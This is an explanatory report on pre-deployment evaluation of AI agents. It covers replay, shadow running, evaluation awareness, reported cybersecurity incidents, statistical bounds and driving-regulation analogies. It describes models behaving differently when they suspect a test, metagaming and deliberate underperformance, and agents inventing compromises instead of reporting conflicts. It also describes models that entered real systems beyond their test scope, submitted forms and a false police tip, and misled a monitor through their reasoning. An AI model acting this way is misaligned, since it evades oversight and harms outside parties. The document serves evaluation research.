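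The audit for unlisted misbehaviour cannot rule out very rare behaviours. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour with a rate above roughly 0.003% (about 20 appearances on average). There is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive. In a retrospective test, the audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model where it first appeared, but that behaviour was relatively common and was the only new one in the period.

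### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to the publication of their conversations. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions based on WildChat had an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

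The public data is much less useful for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Error factors were about 37 times as large in the six categories closely connected to tool use, such as promising to continue a task in the background, as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, which is very different from an agent's long series of tool calls. The comparison also used ChatGPT's production rates, so it did not test predictions for real coding agents, even in those six categories.

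Another obstacle for outsiders is that they usually can't read a model's full reasoning. For misbehaviour other than prohibited content, Williams and colleagues found that the average error factor rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader couldn't see the reasoning, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that results for concealed uncertainty worsened most, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

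### What does a replayed reply show about autonomy?

Deployment simulation forecasts misbehaviour, and none of the 20 categories measures how far a model works without human involvement. The closest is needless confirmation, which the simulation correctly predicted would become less common. The shop could extend the method by grading each replayed step by whether the agent acts, asks the customer or asks the clerk. If the old agent asked the clerk at 30% of these steps and the new one at 10%, the new agent would probably act more autonomously, at least in situations like those on record.

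But the replay ends after one reply, so it can't show how people would respond. Anthropic's usage records suggest that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. In an invented example, the shop's old agent proposes a wrong refund in 4% of cases and the clerk catches three-quarters of them, so the shop pays a wrong refund in 1% of cases. The new agent proposes a wrong refund in only 2% of cases, but it explains its decisions so fluently that the clerk checks less carefully and catches only a quarter of them. The shop now pays a wrong refund in 1.5% of cases, even though the replay correctly predicted that the agent's errors would fall by half.

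The new agent also starts from the old agent's work. If the old agent verified the customer's identity before the point where the conversation was cut, the replay can't show that the new one would have skipped this step. Starting from the customer's first message would avoid the problem, but a person or a simulated user would then have to play the customer. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several simulated turns. Those experiments concerned misbehaviour rates, so they don't show whether longer replays would help predict approvals and interruptions.

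### Tests built from companies' requirements

A company that has never used an agent has no records to replay. It can instead turn its own work into tests, as Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, did with seven companies. Their process has four stages:

1. They choose companies with real tasks for agents and experts who can judge the results.
2. They spend about a month with each company finding out what it needs. One firm asked for Word documents to be converted into a data format, but the job turned out to include working out the timing rules of clinical trials.
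3. They package each task with its instructions, input files and a scoring program, and deliberately keep the vagueness of the original request.
4. They try the tasks on agents and revise the scoring with the company, usually three or four times.

The result is 94 tasks in six fields. In one task, the agent reads 24 internship applications and selects six candidates, and the scoring program compares its choices with the company's actual interview decisions. No agent scored above 39 out of 100 on the recruitment tasks.

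Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest average score, 64.41, among 14 combinations of model and agent product. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. A company could therefore get a misleading forecast if it replayed its records with the model it plans to use but in a different agent product.

Smaller differences are less certain. Lu and colleagues repeated the evaluation only for the best combination, and the 95% confidence interval they report, ±1.83 points, is just the standard deviation of the three runs. The usual 95% interval for so few runs would be about ±4.5 points, which is more than Claude Code's lead over Cursor, which scored 61.85 with the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks, and its grading may be biased towards its own work. On a sample of these tasks, its verdicts agreed with a lenient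 human expert's 89.7% of the time and with a strict one's 85.0% of the time.

AlphaEval measures capability on selected tasks, so a score of 64 doesn't mean an agent would complete 64% of a company's work. Some of the agents' failures are still relevant to autonomy. When a purchasing problem had no solution that met all the requirements, most agents invented a compromise instead of reporting the conflict. An agent that cannot recognise when to hand a task back needs a human to check its results, however well it does on solvable tasks.

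Like a replay, such tests become outdated. Several companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the refund agent would look up today's orders and record the refunds it proposes without issuing them, while a clerk handles the requests as usual. This removes two sources of error in a replay, because the requests are current and the agent can use the real tools for reading data.

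The shop would then compare the agent's proposals with the clerk's decisions. Suppose they agree on 940 of 1,000 requests. Either could be wrong on the other 60, so a second clerk could review those without knowing who made which decision. The second clerk should also check a sample of the 940, since the agent and the first clerk may both have misread the policy.

The comparison is easiest for decisions that take a single step. In longer tasks, the shadow run and the real case diverge after the first action that the software holds back. If the agent wants to ask a customer for a photo of the kettle and the clerk doesn't ask for one, the agent never receives the photo, so it makes its later proposals with less information than it would have had if it were handling the case. An imitator like OpenAI's could supply the missing responses, but that would make the run partly a simulation again.

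Shadow running provides no evidence about how people would supervise the agent if the clerk never sees its proposals. Some companies do show proposals to staff, and Pan and colleagues describe an agent that only proposes repairs to engineers, which is close to shadow running. But the engineers' decisions are then no longer independent of the agent's, so frequent agreement may mean that the plans are good or that the engineers accept them too readily.

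The shop could measure this influence by showing the first clerk the agent's proposals for a random half of the requests and hiding them for the rest. The second clerk would identify the requests where the agent's proposal was wrong. If the first clerk paid a wrong refund on 5% of those requests when the proposal was hidden and on 30% when it was visible, the clerk's approval would be a weak safeguard. The shop would learn this before the agent could move any money.

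## What if the agent misjudges whether it is being tested?

Replay and shadow running both make a test more like live work, but realism isn't enough if the agent behaves differently when it thinks nothing is at stake. The shop's test copy might run the same software as the live shop, and the refund agent could still recognise it because all the invented customers live on the same street. If the agent verifies identities carefully only when it expects to be graded, it will pass the test but be careless with real customers. Researchers call a model's belief that it is being tested, whether right or wrong, evaluation awareness.

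### Two errors and what they do to a measurement

An agent can mistake a test for production. This usually helps an evaluator who wants to know how the agent will behave in production, because it acts as if the consequences were real. But the mistake can spoil a test of capability. An agent asked to break into a practice computer may refuse if it thinks the computer belongs to a real company, and its score will then understate its skill.

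An agent can also mistake production for a test. It may then expose real accounts to risks it would otherwise avoid, or behave unusually well because it expects to be graded. In either case, the production records don't show how it acts when it correctly identifies the work as real.

A little algebra shows when awareness matters. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the agent thinks it is in a test, and *p* the share of production runs in which it thinks so. Let *a* be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test and *b* its failure rate when it thinks the work is real. If nothing else differs between the settings,

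test failure rate − production failure rate = (*q* − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in 1% of cases it believes are tests and 6% of cases it believes are real. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of live requests for tests, the shop will measure a failure rate of 1.5% in the test and get about 5.8% in production. The gap disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. Evaluators therefore need to measure how often the agent suspects a test in each setting and how that suspicion affects what it does.

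### How to measure recognition

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to produce the records and, in separate runs, to judge them. They measured recognition in three ways. One judge read a complete record and classified it as ordinary use or an evaluation. Another searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A third looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario.

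| Source of the records | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in production | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against developers' aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
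| AIME, a set of mathematics questions | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first two rows are good evidence that replaying a chat adds few signs of a test. The model mentioned an alignment test in roughly 54 of 299,000 real replies and 21 of 300,000 replayed ones. The difference is larger than chance would explain, but these mentions are too rare to distort the rate of any common failure.

Classification tests whether a model can recognise an evaluation when asked directly and given the whole record, not whether it considered the possibility during the task. GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-bench record as an evaluation, but its reasoning mentioned grading or oversight in only 29% of them. The judge also relied heavily on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the production records it mistook for evaluations came from people informally trying out the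 model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence of what happened during the task, but it leaves out some of what affects the model's answer and can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how the model o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work. Researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. The model also mixed up "evaluation" and "training environment", so even people who read its reasoning in full struggled to say whether it thought it was being tested.

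Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Between a late stage of o3's capability training and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI is still working on a way to distinguish these two explanations.

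Developers with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) can look for awareness there. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports signs of it in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Counted by turn, the results were:

| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
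| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written statement only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Someone reading only the text would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns, about a sixth of the number with clear internal signs. But the internal method missed nearly three-quarters of the turns where awareness appeared in the text. In 0.8% of all turns, the model wrote that it might be in a test and the method found no matching sign.

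### Recognition and behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. Showing that recognition changes behaviour is harder than showing that it occurs. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is not enough, because the first group may also have the strangest scenarios, and the strangeness could itself change the model's behaviour.

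OpenAI's work on o3 does support a causal effect. Earlier experiments on the released model found that recognizing an alignment test influenced how often it misbehaved. Later work found that this recognition grew during capabilities training that included no alignment tasks. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Misconduct doesn't always fall as metagaming rises. In a test that tempts the model to underperform on purpose, both metagaming (23.5% to 54.5%) and misconduct (1.7% to 10.8%) increased between the end of that training and release. Other parts of the training also changed in that period, so these increases don't establish that one caused the other.

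Recognising a test sometimes changes only how a model presents its work. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where gaming the grader was a high risk. The model hedged more and made a show of being open, but its code didn't change. This might make a grader too generous if it reads the model's report on its work, but wouldn't affect a grader that runs the code.

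Anthropic also withheld full results for three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the developer Simon Willison quotes. It did so because the model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic suspected that the model recognised them even when it didn't say so.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes a similar problem with a more recent model. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and placed a second, forbidden solution in the software around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the forbidden solution in most runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra reasoned about grading in about half of the runs, so it may have held back because it suspected a trap. That it also held back in the other half is some evidence of better behaviour, unless it suspected a trap there too and didn't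 write it down. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When the outside world was real

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described the three escapes through a misconfigured test environment that Krentsel and colleagues discuss. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added the fourth incident and examined the first three in much more depth.

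In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and it didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyberattack safeguards used in the public versions.

| Model | What its reasoning took the outside systems for | What it did | How it ended |
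|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | A replica of the internet, with machines for other contestants | Entered an unrelated company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Copied user data and altered records | The model lost access |
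| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | The run reached its token limit |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this view gave too much weight to what the models said about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would stop it from finishing its task, and partly to recklessness.

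The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified only about 1% of them as real. So the model could recognise the real internet when asked, but rarely did so while pursuing a goal. An evaluator who only asked fresh copies to classify the results would have greatly overestimated the model's awareness during the incident.

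Anthropic then restarted the model at chosen points in the transcript and edited what it had just seen. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, with or without the extra evidence. After an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

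In the formula, *a* and *b* were about equal when Mythos 5 suspected that the target was real, but very different when it was told so. Dividing runs into "thinks it is a test" and "thinks it is real" is therefore too crude. The formula also treats belief as a cause of behaviour, but here the goal of finishing the task seems to have shaped the belief.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In follow-up questions, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had permission to enter. A test for evaluation awareness would have found no problem with its judgement of what was real. Adding a business record that made the company look more real barely changed how often the model acted against the target (69% of reruns before, 67% after). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only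 read and changed nothing. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

The research model stopped by itself, which Anthropic presented in July as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic restarted it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, which shows the risk of reading too much into one good ending.

These reruns are limited because each began partway through a transcript that already contained the model's earlier actions, and in the longer ones another Claude model imitated the tools. Anthropic also built a new simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so the simulation can't show what they would do if they wrongly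 concluded that a real system was fake. Its automated auditor also tried to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test.

Anthropic has a plausible explanation for why models tend to mistake production for a simulation. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. It might then make the same assumption in production whenever the evidence is unclear.

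An agent's written reasoning can also lead a grader to make the same mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Evaluators who use a model to read transcripts should also have it judge the actions without the reasoning.

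### Isolation and instructions

A model may still have internet access after being told it has none. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its evaluation partner could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and monitored the logs during the tests. Neither knew about the open connection until the review in July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions. The review missed the set of runs containing the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

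The false statement also made the test less valid. A model that is told it has no internet access and then reaches a real website has to decide whether to doubt the statement or the website. It can't rely on realistic detail to decide, because designers of such exercises make their simulations realistic on purpose. The result shows how a model handles contradictory information, which may be worth knowing but isn't what Anthropic set out to measure.

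Accurate instructions would have helped, but the effect of a reminder weakened within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Instructions therefore can't replace closing the connection, particularly in runs that last for hours.

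Letting an agent give up seems at least as useful. The research model's practice target had shut down automatically partway through the test. When Anthropic reran that stage with a command for abandoning an impossible task and a promise that using it would carry no penalty, the model used the command within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work.

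ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic has since changed its rules. Outside evaluators must now verify the isolation before a test, state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in the prompt, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live. Software also blocks unexpected internet access and ends the run. Before testing its refund agent, the shop could likewise try to reach the live payment service from the test copy, list the test accounts in the instructions, and give the agent a working command for reporting that it is stuck.

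Closing accidental internet connections doesn't help with tests that need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions, this time during a cybersecurity test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.

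### Tests without the live internet

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases, this time from ordinary web tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's online analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculation.

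Some cases came from mixing practice material with live websites. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic found it more than two months later.

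Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

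The suspension protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less realistic. A stored copy of the web has no new pages, no forms that reach anyone and no sites that change while the agent is working. It may also be easier to recognise as a simulation. When the research model was trying to decide whether its internet was real, it mistook a missing public file store and some implausibly fast replies for signs of a simulation. An offline copy would contain many more such signs, and a model that noticed them would be correct to conclude that its internet was simulated.

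Replay adds few signs that the agent is being tested, at least in chat, but it can't show how an agent behaves on a live website that earlier models never visited. To find that out, an evaluator has to build a convincing imitation of the site or reconnect the agent to the real one under tighter controls. For example, the agent could be allowed to read pages while software holds back every form it tries to submit.

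## How much evidence justifies giving an agent more autonomy?

Suppose the refund agent has handled 20 requests without a mistake, and the shop is considering letting it issue refunds without a clerk's approval. An agent that makes a mistake on one request in ten still has a 12% chance of handling 20 without one. The shop needs to know how high the agent's mistake rate could be despite its clean record, and whether that rate would be acceptable without a clerk approving the refunds.

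### What a run without failures establishes

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

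For large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many runs.

Any failure raises the number of runs the shop needs to keep the bound at 1%, to 473 for one failure and 628 for two. The shop should choose the number of runs and the number of permitted failures before it starts. If it repeats a 299-run test until the agent passes, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

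Allowing no failures also rejects many acceptable agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few failures rejects fewer good agents, but it costs more.

### When the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that every run is a fresh draw from the work the agent will do. Repeating the same tasks breaks this assumption. Suppose the shop runs 20 test requests 15 times each and sees no failures in 300 runs. If the agent always gets the same result on the same request, the repetitions add nothing, and the bound is still 13.9%. In less extreme cases, a common approximation for the effective number of runs is

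*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 37, and the bound is 7.7%. Sierra's finding that GPT-5.5 passes certain banking tasks dependably and fails others suggests that such correlations can be large.

Different tasks can also fail for the same reason. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A fault like this can affect every customer with an accented name, and no number of tests on unaccented names would reveal it.

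Changing the model breaks the assumption too, because 2,995 successes with the old model are not a sample of the new model's behaviour. A change in what customers ask for also breaks it. If 5% of requests are for large refunds, a sample of 299 contains about 15 of them, and 15 successes only put the failure rate on large refunds below 18%. The overall bound of 1% would no longer be valid if large refunds became more common after Christmas.

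### How bad is each failure?

A failure rate treats a duplicate email and a payment to a fraudster as equal. The shop can set a separate limit for each kind of failure by deciding how much it is willing to lose. If it issues *N* refunds a month, each failure of a given kind costs *c*, and it accepts an average monthly loss of *L* from that kind, the highest acceptable rate is *L*/(*Nc*). With 1,000 refunds a month and an accepted loss of $50 for each kind of failure, invented costs give these results:

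| Failure | Cost of each | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confusing message that leads to a complaint | $5 | 1% | 299 |
| A refund to the wrong customer | $100 | 0.05% | About 5,990 |
| Disclosure of a customer's private details | $5,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

The shop can realistically use testing to control the least expensive failure. It will never run the 300,000 independent tests needed for the most expensive one, so it has to make that failure impossible or limit the damage. For example, the order tool could leave out the customer's address, which the agent doesn't need for a refund.

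Car makers face the same problem on a larger scale. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent distance without an injury is 3.9 million miles.

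### How driving regulators combine settings

Regulators can't get enough evidence from road miles alone in time, so they combine several kinds. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, has developed a method with a library of scenarios and five "pillars". DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), a guide from a directorate of the French transport ministry, explains how the parts work together. Each part has a rough equivalent for the refund agent.

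| Part of the method | Use for a car | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario library | Lists traffic situations, including foreseeable dangerous behaviour by others | A list of request types, including fraud |
| Virtual tests | Cover many scenarios, including some too dangerous to stage | Simulated customers and tools |
| Track tests | Check the vehicle on a closed site | A separate copy of the shop's software |
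| Road tests | Check the vehicle in real traffic | A limited pilot |
| Audit | Examines the maker's safety processes and whether the tests together cover the risks | A review of the integration record and test results |
| Monitoring in service | Finds problems after release and adds new scenarios to the library | Production records |

The process is a loop. Simulation may reveal a difficult scenario that engineers then stage on a track. Differences between the virtual and physical runs of a scenario help them correct the simulator. An accident in service becomes a new scenario for every later test.

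DGITM also recommends randomizing scenario details, such as another car's speed, so that developers can't tune a vehicle to a known list. The shop could do the same by drawing new order histories and complaints for each test, which would also reduce the problem of repeated tasks.

### Checking the simulator before trusting it

Simulation can supply most of the test runs only if its results are credible. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets out how to assess their credibility. Assessors consider what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits its purpose.

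The manufacturer has to list the scenarios it used to validate the simulator and explain why the remaining difference between simulated and real results is acceptable. It also has to keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification. If the simulator uses random numbers, engineers must be able to repeat a run exactly. The depth of the assessment depends on how badly a wrong result could hurt someone and how much the result influences the verdict on the vehicle.

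The outcome is an "envelope", the range of uses for which the simulator counts as evidence. The refund agent's simulator might qualify for undisputed faults but not for disputes over whether damage counts as a fault, because simulated customers push back less in these than real ones do. For each kind of request inside the envelope, the shop should know the false clearance risk, which is the share of simulated passes that fail in the real setting.

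Even a credible simulator can't replace physical tests under the European Union's regulation. The approval authority must carry out or witness track and road tests, and it must check how the vehicle reacts to deliberately introduced faults. However, it is the manufacturer who must justify how much the simulator may differ from reality, so how rigorously the simulator is checked depends on whether the authority is willing to reject a weak justification.

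Standards bodies are still working out the details. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, published in October 2026, sets out a scheme for qualifying whole virtual test environments, but it doesn't cover the individual models inside them.

### Are the global driving rules in force?

The World Forum adopted global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials, have their safety management audited, and keep monitoring their vehicles after release.

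These rules are not yet in force, but should take effect at about the end of January 2027. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, and it takes effect on adoption. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who also expects January. UN News gave an earlier date, roughly a month after the vote.

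The forum adopted an identical set of rules under a second treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this version also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Each member is expected to start its own process for bringing the rules into national law, but it can decline if it explains why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Unlike under the first treaty, approval in one of these countries does not automatically count in another.

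### Why California stopped counting disengagements

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning every time the car left autonomous mode. The count was an unreliable measure of how much human help a car needed because it included routine and precautionary takeovers. A company could improve its figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before stepping in, or by testing on easier roads.

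The California Department of Motor Vehicles dropped the reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. These cases are closer to what a regulator wants to know about, but identifying them requires a judgement about why the driver took over. Companies and other interested parties had asked for the change, partly to reduce their reporting work.

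Approval and interruption rates for AI agents have the same weakness. If the shop rewarded a low intervention rate, clerks would have a reason to intervene less. The shop would do better to record why a clerk intervened each time and whether the agent's proposal was wrong.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect immediately and others phased in later. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must prepare a safety case.

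The required 50,000 miles are far too few to demonstrate a low death rate. Kalra and Paddock's figure for that is 275 million miles without a death, 5,500 times as many. Driving the required miles can expose common faults, but the argument about rare and severe ones has to come from the safety case.

The rules also let the state reduce a company's autonomy after approval. The department can limit a fleet's size, its speed, where it drives and in what weather, so it can respond to a problem in fog by banning driving in fog, without taking every car off the road. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that since 1 July police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

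### Autonomy cases and certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a similar process for AI agents. To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case. In the autonomy case, the developer would argue that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher, and state the evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

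The certificate would apply to a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that can change a database, or moved the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate would be invalid until the developer submitted a new case. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates.

Nobody has tested this process. The hardest part to prove is "no higher", because the developer has to show that something doesn't happen. Even if the refund agent consults the clerk whenever it should in 299 independent tests, it might still fail to do so in up to 1% of cases. A software block that makes the agent wait for the clerk would be much stronger evidence. At level 5, the top of the scale, "no higher" doesn't restrict the agent at all. The certificate is also little evidence of quality, because an agent can consult the clerk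 whenever it should and still propose wrong refunds.

An autonomy case is therefore more useful as part of a safety case, one of the uses Feng and colleagues suggest, than on its own. The shop could cite the agent's habit of consulting the clerk as one reason to expect few wrong payments, but it would also need evidence that the clerk catches them.

### A pass mark that rises with autonomy

Tuan and Sanyal propose a more detailed scheme for companies in regulated industries. It starts with an "operational envelope" that lists the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety rules it must never break, the regulations that apply, and its level of autonomy. The scheme has four levels of permitted autonomy:

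| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| L0, Suggest | Recommend actions, each of which a human must approve |
| L1, Plan | Propose a plan, which a human approves before it starts |
| L2, Execute | Act within set limits and ask for help when unsure |
| L3, Delegate | Act alone within the envelope and report afterwards |

The agent then faces automatically generated test scenarios. If it passes at least 95% of them, the software lets it into production. Between 80% and 95%, a human has to review the case, and below 80% the software blocks the agent. A digital signature ties the resulting certificate to one version of the code, the model and the rules behind the tests, so changing any of them invalidates the certificate.

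Tuan and Sanyal require more scenarios and a higher pass mark for higher levels of autonomy. This is sensible because, with less human checking, more of the agent's errors reach the live system. But they state the principle as an axiom and give no evidence for how much the requirements should rise from one level to the next. No agent in their pilot reached the 95% pass mark. They describe this mark and the 80% mark as illustrative, and have not calibrated either against incidents in real deployments.

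They tested only how the scenarios are generated. They compared four ways of prompting a language model to write them, using a checklist of 125 legal requirements from finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam.

| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected when run |
|---|---|---|
| Job and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Invented user types and test categories | 33% | 53% |
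| Extracts from a collection of industry rules | 45% | 57% |
| The same collection in structured form | 48% | 40% |

The structured collection, which the proposed scheme relies on, covered significantly more requirements than the invented user types. Its lead over the other two methods could be due to chance, as could the differences in fault detection. Even the best method left about half of the requirements untested, so an agent could pass every scenario without being tested on many of the rules that apply to it. The proposed certificate requires 95% coverage.

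The evidence has other weaknesses. A language model judged all the results, and the same person designed both the collection of rules and the checklist. The paper discloses that Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform.

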